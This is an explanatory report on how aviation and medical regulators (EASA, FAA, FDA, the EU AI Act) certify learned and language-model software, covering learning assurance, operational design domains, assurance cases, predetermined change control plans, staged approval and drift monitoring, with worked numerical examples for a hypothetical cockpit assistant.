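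A pilot takes longer to find an item, or to notice that it is missing, when its position on the screen can change. Suppose a screen has 12 items and a pilot needs a third of a second to look at each. If the landing distance is always at the top left, one glance is enough. If it could be anywhere, the pilot needs an average of 6.5 glances, or about 2.2 seconds. To find out that it is missing, the pilot has to look at all 12 items, which takes 4 seconds. On a fixed screen, the pilot can see at once that it is missing, because its usual position is empty.

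Changing content in a fixed position can also mislead readers. Layton's tool used the same map for current and forecast weather, and some pilots used the forecast to plan the first part of a flight, apparently without realising which one they were looking at. Layton and colleagues conclude that including this information on a screen is not enough if it does not stand out.

Training also becomes less useful. A crew can practise with version A's 40 messages but not with the 665,280 layouts of the earlier composed screen, so the layout that appeared in an emergency would almost certainly be new to them. The applicant would struggle to show that such behaviour was predictable to a trained crew, as section 25.1302 requires. Personalised screens also make it harder for two pilots to work together, because one may refer to an item that is elsewhere on the other's display or missing from it.

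The company can avoid much of this by fixing the positions and letting only the contents vary. The landing distance would always appear at the top left, and if version B supplied no value, the space would show "Not calculated".

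## What do aviation authorities propose for learned software?

Fixed positions make version B easier to read, but they give the authority no evidence about the model that writes the text. For conventional software, DO-178C provides this evidence through links between requirements and code. Training removes the most important of those links in both versions, and authorities and standards bodies are working on substitutes.

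### Where the trace breaks

Suppose version A has to meet the requirement "Show message 12 when the aircraft loses a hydraulic system." The developer labels thousands of simulated failures with the right message and trains a network on them, instead of writing code that compares the pressure with a limit. This produces a short program and perhaps 50,000 numerical weights, and no reviewer can point to the weights that implement message 12.

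Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that structural coverage also loses its value for neural networks. Every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. The altimeter's coverage report could show that nobody had tested old pressure data, but a network's report could look the same after one test as after a million.

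The training examples also partly replace the requirements. If the developer forgets to include failures with two faults at once, the model will still output a message for them, and the gap will not show up as missing code.

### Levels of automation and levels of harm

EASA's framework first classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. The descriptions come from EASA's 2026 conference paper, and the examples are illustrations.

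| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting engine data in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person perceive, analyse or decide | Both versions of the cockpit assistant |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | An assistant that enters a diversion into the navigation system, which the crew can cancel |
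| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A drone that chooses its own emergency landing site |

These levels do not measure harm, which the development assurance level addresses separately. Both versions of the assistant are at level 1 because the pilots make every decision, but wrong advice about a runway could still be hazardous. A level 1 system can therefore need a strict development assurance level. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and expects applicants to show that the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

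According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning only in parts that need assurance level C or lower. The company cannot avoid this limit by arguing that the model is a small part of a larger system, because the model must meet its assigned level in full. If the worst advice could be hazardous, which normally calls for level B, the company would have to remove that advice or wait until EASA accepts machine learning at that level.

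### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests move from small parts to the whole system up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For version A, the work would run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write requirements for the machine-learning constituent, which is the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. One might be to choose the right message in at least 99% of failures.
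2. They collect, label and check the data, then divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train several models on the training set and use the validation set to choose one.
4. They verify that model on the test set, which completes the first V.
5. They convert the frozen model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They verify the converted model, then test it as part of the whole system.

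Step 5 is necessary because developers train models on powerful computers, with programming tools that may not suit certified avionics. The onboard version may use numbers with fewer digits, and the extra rounding could change the choice between two nearly tied messages. The company can compare the two versions' choices, as it would after an update. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers can assess such changes only after integrating the software and hardware, because testing either separately would not reveal them.

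The rest of the aircraft's software stays under the existing standards.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls the new kind of evidence learning assurance. It covers the planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust. If version A is wrong on 0.2% of its training failures but 3% of new ones, it has partly memorised the examples and generalises poorly. If a 20-foot change in altitude makes it switch messages for no good reason, it is not robust.

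Much of the evidence concerns the data, which should be complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the conditions in service. Label errors limit what a test can show. If version A is wrong in 1% of failures and experts have mislabelled 2% of the test set, the company will measure an error rate of almost 3%. The experts can recheck every case where the model and the label disagree, but will miss those where both make the same mistake.

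The three data sets also have to be independent. A simulator might record a failure once a second for ten minutes, producing 600 nearly identical cases. If the company splits them randomly between the training and test sets, the model will have trained on a close copy of almost every test case. Keeping each simulated flight in a single set avoids this.

EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model could do on new data. Learning theory offers one. If the weights can take N different combinations of values and the developer has n independent training cases, then with 95% confidence:

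error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((ln N + 3) / 2n)

A small network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each has N = 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of weights, so ln N is about 55,000. With 100,000 training cases, the margin is 53 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. For a language model with a billion 16-bit weights, a margin of one percentage point would require about 55 trillion independent cases. More refined theory can give smaller margins, but a separate test set, analysed with the 3/n rule, is usually the practical choice.

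The framework expects developers to be able to trace each version of a model from raw data through training to the delivered file. But a company that buys a finished language model can document only its own later training, and may not know whether the supplier had already trained the model on the test questions.

### The operational design domain as a stand-in

An evaluator who cannot trace a message to a rule can still ask whether the developer designed and tested the model for the conditions in which the message appeared. The operational design domain is the declared set of conditions for which the model is designed. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that the agency treats this domain as a "proxy" for traceability.

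EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the narrower design domain of its AI part. The operational domain might be "flights by this aircraft type up to 41,000 feet, in any permitted weather". The design domain has to describe the inputs the model receives, such as an altitude with an error of up to 20 feet, a wind report less than an hour old and no more than three active faults. Conventional software can check these limits in flight and show "Advice unavailable" when an input falls outside them.

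Werner and colleagues point out that EASA gives limited guidance on getting from the first description to the second. It is easy to make mistakes in this step. For example, if the engineers include every kind of weather but forget that a wind report may be missing, the model will receive a blank value that it never saw in training.

The company then has to show that its data cover the domain. It might divide the conditions as follows:

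| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Fault | 50 |
| Altitude band | 8 |
| Fuel remaining | 5 |
| Distance to the nearest airport | 5 |
| Wind | 4 |
| Visibility | 4 |

These make 160,000 combinations. Engineers can exclude the impossible ones, such as a take-off fault at cruising altitude, but ten examples of each remaining combination could still take more than a million simulations. If the company requires only that every pair of values appears together, it needs at least 400 examples (50 faults × 8 altitude bands). Testing pairs is practical, but could miss a mistake that occurs only when a particular fault coincides with low fuel and strong wind.

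Even full coverage only partly replaces the missing trace. It shows that the developer considered such conditions, but the model may still choose the wrong message in them.

### Which documents cover language models?

EASA has put forward its framework in two documents, and neither is final. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for AI levels 1 and 2 in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications address supervised and unsupervised learning, and a later extension will deal with reinforcement learning and generative AI. The proposal therefore covers version A's kind of model but not version B's. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

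The second document, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI Concept Paper, is guidance rather than law. EASA published it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds coverage of level 3 AI, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

EASA's announcement does not mention language models, but other sources suggest that the draft covers them. Waller's EASA slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, appear to place them under hybrid AI, which combines learning with symbolic methods. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft explicitly includes generative language models and would allow off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. Allowing these models would help a company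 that cannot document its supplier's training data, but its case would then depend more on testing, which works best where the permitted failure rate is fairly high.

The essay also describes a proposed credit that would let an applicant lower the required assurance level by one step if the AI makes operations safer overall. The credit would not apply to catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not fall below a set minimum. If EASA allowed the credit for a hazardous condition, version B might move from level B to level C. The company would first have to show that crews do better with the assistant than with their checklists alone, including when the assistant is wrong.

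Industry is writing a more detailed standard through a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, that dates from 2019. SAE calls the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports that an SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to address. At that time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in June 2026 ELISA (2026), in slides for a workshop on software tools, gave the end of the year. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so early users will have few examples to follow.

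The first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, that is, on examples labelled with the correct answers. Applicants cannot use it if the hazard assessment requires a level above C. It also leaves out human factors and information security, but the committee is preparing separate reports on both.

Version A could fit these limits. A frozen version B would meet the first condition but probably not the second. A language model first learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. An applicant might call that supervised learning because the text itself supplies the answer, but developers usually then reward the model for preferred answers, which is reinforcement learning. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover that technique in a second version of their standard.

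| Document | Standing in early December 2026 | Does it cover version B? |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, not adopted | No |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Apparently, for less critical uses |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first version | Unpublished draft | Probably not |

### The FAA's approach

EASA is writing general guidance before it approves many products. The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications and settles new questions in project-specific documents called issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace companies, want a common standard because companies may otherwise have to certify the same system twice.

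Their main American example is a neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. It recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its design domain, its training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance at level D, and the FAA approved the issue paper that records it. The network had to meet all the usual requirements for that level.

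This is useful evidence that a learned system can get through the existing process. It is weaker evidence that version B could, because Collins could presumably compare its network with the original algorithm for as many flights as it liked, and version B has no original to imitate.

The FAA also objects that the draft standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. A company could document every data set and training run and still produce a model that gives bad advice. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

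| Characteristic | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expected output | Share of test failures with the right message | Many different texts may be right |
| Behaviour inside and outside the design domain | Which message appears, including after an unfamiliar fault | What the text tells the crew to do |
| Expected error on new inputs | Rate of wrong messages | Rate of harmful texts, once people have agreed what counts as harmful |
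| Confidence in the output | Probability that the message is right | Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | Whether the message changes | Whether the meaning changes |
| Completeness of the data | Coverage of the design domain | Largely unknown for a purchased model |

SAE International and EUROCAE say that the draft is performance-based and ties requirements for performance and data quality to the needs of the system. An authority also has good reason to ask for process evidence as well as test results. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that no finite test set can certify a model across a large input space. For example, if the developer left all failures above 30,000 feet out of both the training and test sets, the test results could look excellent, and only a review of the data would show the gap.

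### Arguing from evidence to a claim

An applicant without a suitable standard to follow can instead present an assurance case, a structured argument made by dividing a safety claim into smaller claims and linking each to evidence. The applicant should also state the reasons for doubting each claim and answer them.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes such a case for a form of ACAS Xu in which stored corrections override a neural network. Its central claim is that the combined system always gives the advisory in the original table. In the underlying study, researchers divided a simplified version of the problem into 304,000 regions. Proof tools checked whether the network agreed with the table throughout each region, and the system stored the table's advisories wherever the tools could not confirm agreement. These checks also cover the situations between the points that individual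 tests would sample.

The study fixed both aircraft's speeds, so a reviewer could doubt that the result applies to encounters at other speeds. The applicant could answer by repeating the proof at those speeds or by restricting the system to the two studied. A reviewer could also doubt the table itself, and the applicant would then need separate evidence of how its designers calculated it.

The Overarching Properties, which came out of work by the FAA, NASA and industry, give such an argument a general structure. They reduce approval to three properties:

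- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people need from the system.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what that definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

A company can demonstrate these properties with whatever evidence suits its technology, so it does not need to trace every weight to a requirement. But it must persuade the authority that the evidence is sufficient.

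### A case for version B as a weather summariser

Suppose the company limits version B to summarising the destination's weather report, and the authority agrees that a wrong summary would have minor effects. The original report stays on the screen beside the summary.

For intent, pilots can list what a summary must contain: wind, visibility, cloud and any warning. The company can check that list in simulator sessions and against existing briefing practice.

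The company can check correctness by comparing summaries with the reports they came from. FAA guidance gives 10⁻³ per flight hour as a reference limit for a minor condition. If the crew reads one summary on each two-hour flight, at most 1 summary in 500 may be wrong. The company would then need 1,500 varied summaries without an error, by the 3/n rule. Pilots could check that many in 25 hours at a minute each.

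Innocuity requires preventing version B from writing "Conditions are suitable for landing." A grammar could restrict the text to numbers and about 200 weather words, excluding "safe", "suitable" and "land". Reviewers can read the whole vocabulary, and conventional software can enforce it.

The most serious doubt concerns the classification as minor, which assumes that crews will keep reading the original report. Suppose 2% of arrivals involve a thunderstorm, version B omits it from 1 summary in 500, and 30% of crews read only the summary. With half a summary per flight hour, a crew would miss the storm at this rate:

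0.5 × 0.02 × 0.002 × 0.3 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

That would be acceptable if the effect were major, but 60 times too high if it were hazardous. The company could address the doubt by having conventional software copy every warning code from the report onto the screen. It would also need simulator evidence that crews notice those warnings. With both, the case looks plausible, largely because conventional software would handle the information whose omission could do the most harm.

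### A case for version B as an emergency adviser

Now suppose version B advises the crew where to land after a system failure, and wrong advice could be hazardous. The argument has the same structure, but each part lacks evidence.

| Property | Evidence needed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A complete account of good advice for every failure in the design domain | Engineers have checklists for individual failures, but not for every combination of fault, weather, fuel and position |
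| Correctness | An error rate below 1 in 10,000 failures | 30,000 independent, realistic scenarios, and a model good enough to pass them |
| Innocuity | Proof that nothing else the model has learned can affect its advice | A way to find and remove what the model does not need |

Innocuity is especially hard to show for a general language model, which may have learned the handbooks of other aircraft and much other material irrelevant to the cockpit. If version B mixes a step from another aircraft's procedure into its advice, the step may still seem plausible. The company can test for such mixtures, but it has no list of everything the model has learned.

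It could instead narrow the claim by confining version B to an airport slot and relying on a run-time monitor for much of the evidence. The case would then have to address each danger the monitor does not check, such as a storm at the chosen airport, with another check or evidence about what crews do.

### Can an argument persuade without proving anything?

People who write an assurance case usually want the product to pass, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for flaws. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it missed serious hazards, partly because many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe.

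An argument that depends on many claims can also be weaker than it seems. Suppose the case for version B depends on five claims, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. If their doubts are independent, they should be only 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵). If any false claim would mean a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, the 23% chance that at least one is false adds 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ to the expected rate. That alone is 230 times the limit for a hazardous condition, even if version B would almost never fail with all five claims true.

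Defenders of assurance cases can reply that the established method also depends on an argument. DO-178C relies on the assumption that meeting its objectives will produce sufficiently safe software, but it does not fully justify that assumption. An explicit case at least lets reviewers find and challenge weak claims. Reviewers who did not help write the case should be responsible for raising doubts, and the authority should be able to reject the case when a doubt is poorly answered.

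The reply is a persuasive defence of writing the argument down, but a new case still lacks the support that DO-178C has from decades of experience with certified software. Nobody has comparable experience with language models that advise pilots in emergencies.

Another objection is that language has no natural boundaries. Engineers can specify an altitude range of 0 to 41,000 feet and check whether a reading falls inside it, but they cannot do this for everything a pilot might type about a strange smell, because questions are as hard to group by meaning as advice is.

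The company can avoid part of this problem by not accepting questions. Engineers can then declare a design domain for version B's inputs much as they would for version A's, although the domain does not limit the text version B produces. If the company later adds a box for typed questions, conventional software can check a question's length and characters, but not whether the question belongs to the domain the company tested.

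## Can changes be authorised before they are made?

An approval covers the version of a product that the authority reviewed. When the company retrains that version, someone has to decide how much of the original evidence to produce again. In aviation, this decision depends on what the change could affect.

### Major and minor changes

Under US aviation rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. EU rules make much the same distinction.

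A company can make a minor change before sending the FAA any supporting data, as long as it uses a method the agency has accepted. In the EU, some design organisations are authorised to classify changes and approve the minor ones themselves. For a major change, the applicant has to show that the changed product complies with the rules, sometimes including rules newer than those in the original certification basis. If a change is so extensive that almost the whole design has to be investigated again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

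Correcting a spelling mistake in message 12 would almost certainly be a minor change. Retraining version A would probably be a major one, because crews might see a different message after the same failure.

Engineers support the classification with a change-impact analysis. They trace everything the changed item could affect, such as other requirements, shared data, memory, timing and crew procedures, and then decide which tests to repeat. Suppose the company lets the altimeter show pressure data up to two seconds old instead of one. Programmers change one number, and testers supply data 1.9 and 2.1 seconds old. Safety engineers have more to consider, because in a descent of 6,000 feet per minute the displayed altitude could now be 200 feet out instead of 100.

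This analysis works poorly for retraining. Training on electrical faults may adjust all of version A's weights, and engineers have no link they can use to confirm that its advice on hydraulic failures has stayed the same. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that retraining raises new certification questions, which researchers are still developing methods to answer. Until those methods exist, the safe course is to repeat every test.

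The company could limit the effect of each change by using several small networks. ACAS Xu has 45, each for a separate group of situations, so its developers can retrain one and leave the other 44 unchanged. They would still have to test the whole system again, because it can switch between networks during an encounter.

Aviation regulators already authorise a few kinds of change in advance, such as new navigation data and changes to user-modifiable software, but not a new model that advises pilots. Medical regulators authorise a wider range of changes in advance.

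### The FDA's change control plan

A US manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under Section 515C, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the manufacturer does not need a new submission if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get an unsafe or ineffective device authorised by promising to improve it.

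In February 2020, before the law provided for authorising changes in advance, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. Its developer had included a plan for later modifications.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The agency issued the current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025, with the same structure. If aviation had such plans, one for version A might look like this:

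| Part | What the FDA wants from it | What version A's plan might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, with the reason for it and the resulting performance | Retraining once a year on new electrical failures, with the same inputs and the same 40 messages |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and install the update | 3,000 new test cases, at most 1% wrong messages, and no new mistakes on 500 critical cases |
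| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | The model may get worse at hydraulic failures, which the 500 critical cases cover |

The manufacturer sets the pass marks before it knows how the new model performs, so it cannot lower them to suit a disappointing result. It also has to explain how users will learn about the update. For a cockpit assistant, that might include telling crews that it now recommends diverting earlier after a generator fails.

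### What a plan can and cannot include

The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. They may improve measured performance, extend the software to new sources of the same kind of input, or adapt it to a group of patients within the population it already serves. A plan cannot change the intended use. The agency illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

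| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Adding two smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | Adding a thermal camera, or offering a version to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

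In the ventilator example, the change was on the list, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because it did not follow the agreed test. If it released the update without one, the device would generally be legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

The intensive care example also shows how to stop small losses from adding up. The retrained alarm may detect slightly fewer unstable patients, but only within a fixed margin. Suppose the original detects 95% of them and the margin is two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version with the one before, five updates could lower the rate to 85% without failing a test. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer compares every version with the original, so the rate should stay at 93% or above. Similarly, a company that seeks clearance because its device is equivalent to a competitor's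 must by law compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not one later changed under a plan.

Repeated attempts can also let an unacceptable model pass by luck. If each such model has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer trains 20 of them and tests each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure.

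The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, the kind of learning AI that aviation treats as a research topic. The agency suggests that manufacturers limit the range of such updates. A plan can allow different changes at different hospitals if it describes the local conditions that justify them.

### Can a plan describe a replacement language model?

Version A could have both a permitted-output list and a change control plan, which lists permitted changes. The display software would show only the 40 approved messages no matter how the company retrained the model, so the plan would only have to address how well the new model chooses among them.

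Version B has no such list, so its plan would have to do more. Suppose the company wants to replace its language model with the supplier's next one. It could try to describe the change in three ways:

| Description | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| How the supplier will build the new model | The supplier may not have decided yet, and may not disclose it |
| How the new model's output will differ | The wording of almost every answer may change |
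| Which tests the new model must pass | Any model that passes qualifies, including one with a new fault that the tests miss |

Only the tests are practical, but they do not describe a specific change. They would be used to approve models that nobody has seen yet. This might be acceptable for weather summaries, which need 1,500 clean cases, but emergency advice would need 30,000 realistic ones for every new model.

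A plan could more easily cover changes to the parts of the system around the model. The company might replace a checklist in the retrieval system with the manufacturer's new edition, or tighten the grammar to permit fewer texts. Engineers can prove that the new grammar adds no sentences, but they would still have to check that it hasn't removed a warning the crew needs.

### What the FDA's advisers said

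The FDA asked its outside advisers about generative devices at a two-day meeting in November 2024. According to its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the agency pointed out that these devices can have "potentially unbounded outputs" and often rely on general-purpose models that change quickly and are not themselves medical devices.

The advisers wanted manufacturers to report error rates, repeatability, known failures and whether the model is frozen. They recognised that a manufacturer may be unable to supply all of this when another company built the model, and recommended finding ways to reduce the resulting uncertainty. They thought change control plans were a useful framework for monitoring devices across several sites, but did not explain how a plan could describe a new language model.

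According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), Keith Dreyer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham proposed monitoring the device's outputs and separately validating any change in the underlying model. At the same meeting, Steven Posnack suggested a limited release under controlled conditions between authorisation and nationwide use. An FDA official said that the agency had authorised 950 AI devices, none of them generative or adaptive.

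A year later the committee considered a hypothetical language model that a doctor would prescribe to treat depression at home. The FDA then asked about extending it to people without a prescription, people without a diagnosis, other conditions and children. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the advisers were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and monitoring to stop the device's function from drifting from its intended use.

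The same model could run in all of these products, but each extension changes who relies on it and what happens when it is wrong, so a change control plan would be the wrong way to authorise these extensions. Drift in use is harder to control, because a patient can start asking a depression chatbot about medication without the manufacturer changing anything.

### A cleared device and a new discussion paper

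The FDA has since cleared a device that includes a language model, on 23 December 2025. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies it as UpDoc V1.0, prescription software that helps adults manage their insulin. The company announced the clearance the following June. According to the law firm Steptoe, patients talk to the language model, but a fixed, deterministic algorithm calculates the dose under a treatment plan their doctor defines.

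This separation should make later changes easier to assess. If the company replaced the language model, the dosing algorithm would remain the same and engineers could concentrate on the conversation. They would still have to check the data passed from the model to the algorithm. If a new model recorded a spoken blood sugar reading of 115 as 150, for example, the algorithm could work as designed and still calculate the wrong dose.

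UpDoc is therefore weak evidence that the FDA would clear a model that composes the medical advice itself. Cognita Chest X-Ray, which drafts radiology reports, is closer to such a model. It received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in March 2026, according to *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026). The designation gives a developer closer contact with the FDA during development and review, but does not authorise the product.

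In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating generative devices (FDA, 2026). The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the proposed framework rates risk higher the more directive or autonomous the software is and the more harm a wrong output could do. Katten, another law firm, describes a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on physician training, in which the developer would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use.

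Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* reports that a modified device would repeat the same benchmarks, possibly under a change control plan. The FDA also asks what should happen when the supplier of the underlying model triggers the change. Repeating the benchmarks is a sensible minimum, but a benchmark with 300 cases would have a 74% chance of missing a new mistake that affects 1 patient in 1,000, even if all the cases resembled real patients.

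The paper contains questions and proposals, not rules. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and medical technology companies sent hundreds of comments.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if both of these are true:

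- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or changes the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

Under the Act's explicit rule for systems that continue to learn in use, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. A company that retrains a frozen model between releases would have to rely on the general definition, which does not specify how precisely the company must have planned the change. Writing "We will update the model periodically" should not be enough, because the exception would then cover almost any update.

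Customers can take on these duties too. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act and must meet the provider's obligations.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft equipment. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which is why EASA is preparing its own rules.

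### Approval in stages

An authority can also keep the product the same and relax oversight as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

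| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 101 to 500 | Review every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Check a weekly sample |

The design combines a list of permitted outputs with a gradual release. The list limits the harm a wrong choice can do, and the first stage of the release prevents most wrong choices from reaching patients.

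By the 3/n rule, 100 clean cases support a limit of 3% on the rate of harmful decisions, and 500 support a limit of 0.6%. Rarer problems could easily escape notice:

| True rate of harmful decisions | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

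A limit of 0.6% may be reasonable for acne creams, if the worst likely result is irritated skin, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill. The figures also hold only if the reviewing physicians notice every harmful decision and later patients resemble the first 500. If the pilot starts with adults and later attracts more teenagers, the early cases will be weaker evidence.

Weekly samples detect common problems slowly. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, physicians check 20 of them, and an update makes 2% of its decisions harmful. The physicians would have a 33% chance of seeing a harmful decision each week and would find the first after three weeks on average. By then, about 12 patients would have received one. A larger sample for the first few weeks after each update would shorten the delay. If the company replaces the model, it should ideally return to the first stage,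 because the test on 500 patients was of the old model.

Utah's earlier pilot shows why staged review is useful. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Before the pilot's results came in, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cited company data that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that reviewing physicians agreed with only 91% of its recommendations to renew during the first five months. Although the sample was small, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and a disagreement does not always mean the AI was wrong, 91% is low enough to justify keeping physicians involved.

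Doctronic's next stages also depend on counts. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an intermediate stage in which physicians review another 1,000 renewals after they are issued. Reaching a count should not be enough by itself to relax the checks. If physicians disagree with 9% of the first 250 renewals, the company needs to explain those 22 or so cases before the AI prescribes alone.

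### Replacing a version safely

A staged release works only if everyone knows which version produced each result. Version pinning means keeping the same version in service until the company deliberately replaces it. For version B, the company would record the model file, its instructions, the retrieved documents, the software that runs it and the number format. A checksum can confirm that every aircraft has the same files.

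Before an update, the company runs regression tests, which repeat old cases to see whether anything has got worse. Suppose the old model gives wrong advice in 20 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 12. The new model might have fixed 12 mistakes and introduced 4 new ones. Those four deserve investigation, because a crew in those situations would be better off with the old version. If all four involve hydraulic failures, the company should probably reject the update even though the total number of mistakes has fallen.

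In shadow operation, the new version receives real inputs but the crew does not see its output. Engineers compare its advice with the old version's and with what experts later judge to be right. If a relevant failure occurs once per 1,000 flight hours, a fleet of 200 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have about 600 such failures a year. Six months of shadow operation could provide the 300 clean cases that a major failure condition requires, but the 30,000 cases for a hazardous condition would take 50 years. Shadow operation also gives no evidence about how crews would react to the new advice.

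The company can save space on board by recording the model's inputs in flight and running the new version on them on the ground. The recordings must include every input to the model, such as the crew's earlier questions, or the test will not reproduce what would have happened in flight.

### Detecting drift and going back

Performance can fall even if the model hasn't changed. In drift monitoring, the company compares the inputs and outputs in service with those from training and testing. Suppose version A recommended diverting in 10% of the failures it was tested on, but does so in 18 of the next 100 real failures. If the underlying rate were still 10%, a count that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The cause could be a sensor fault, a new route or a stormy winter, so the company should investigate rather than retrain the model automatically.

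Monitoring all 40 messages this way would produce false alarms. If each message has a 1% chance of triggering one, and the chances are independent, the company has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in every 100 failures. The company can set a stricter threshold, but it will then take longer to notice real drift.

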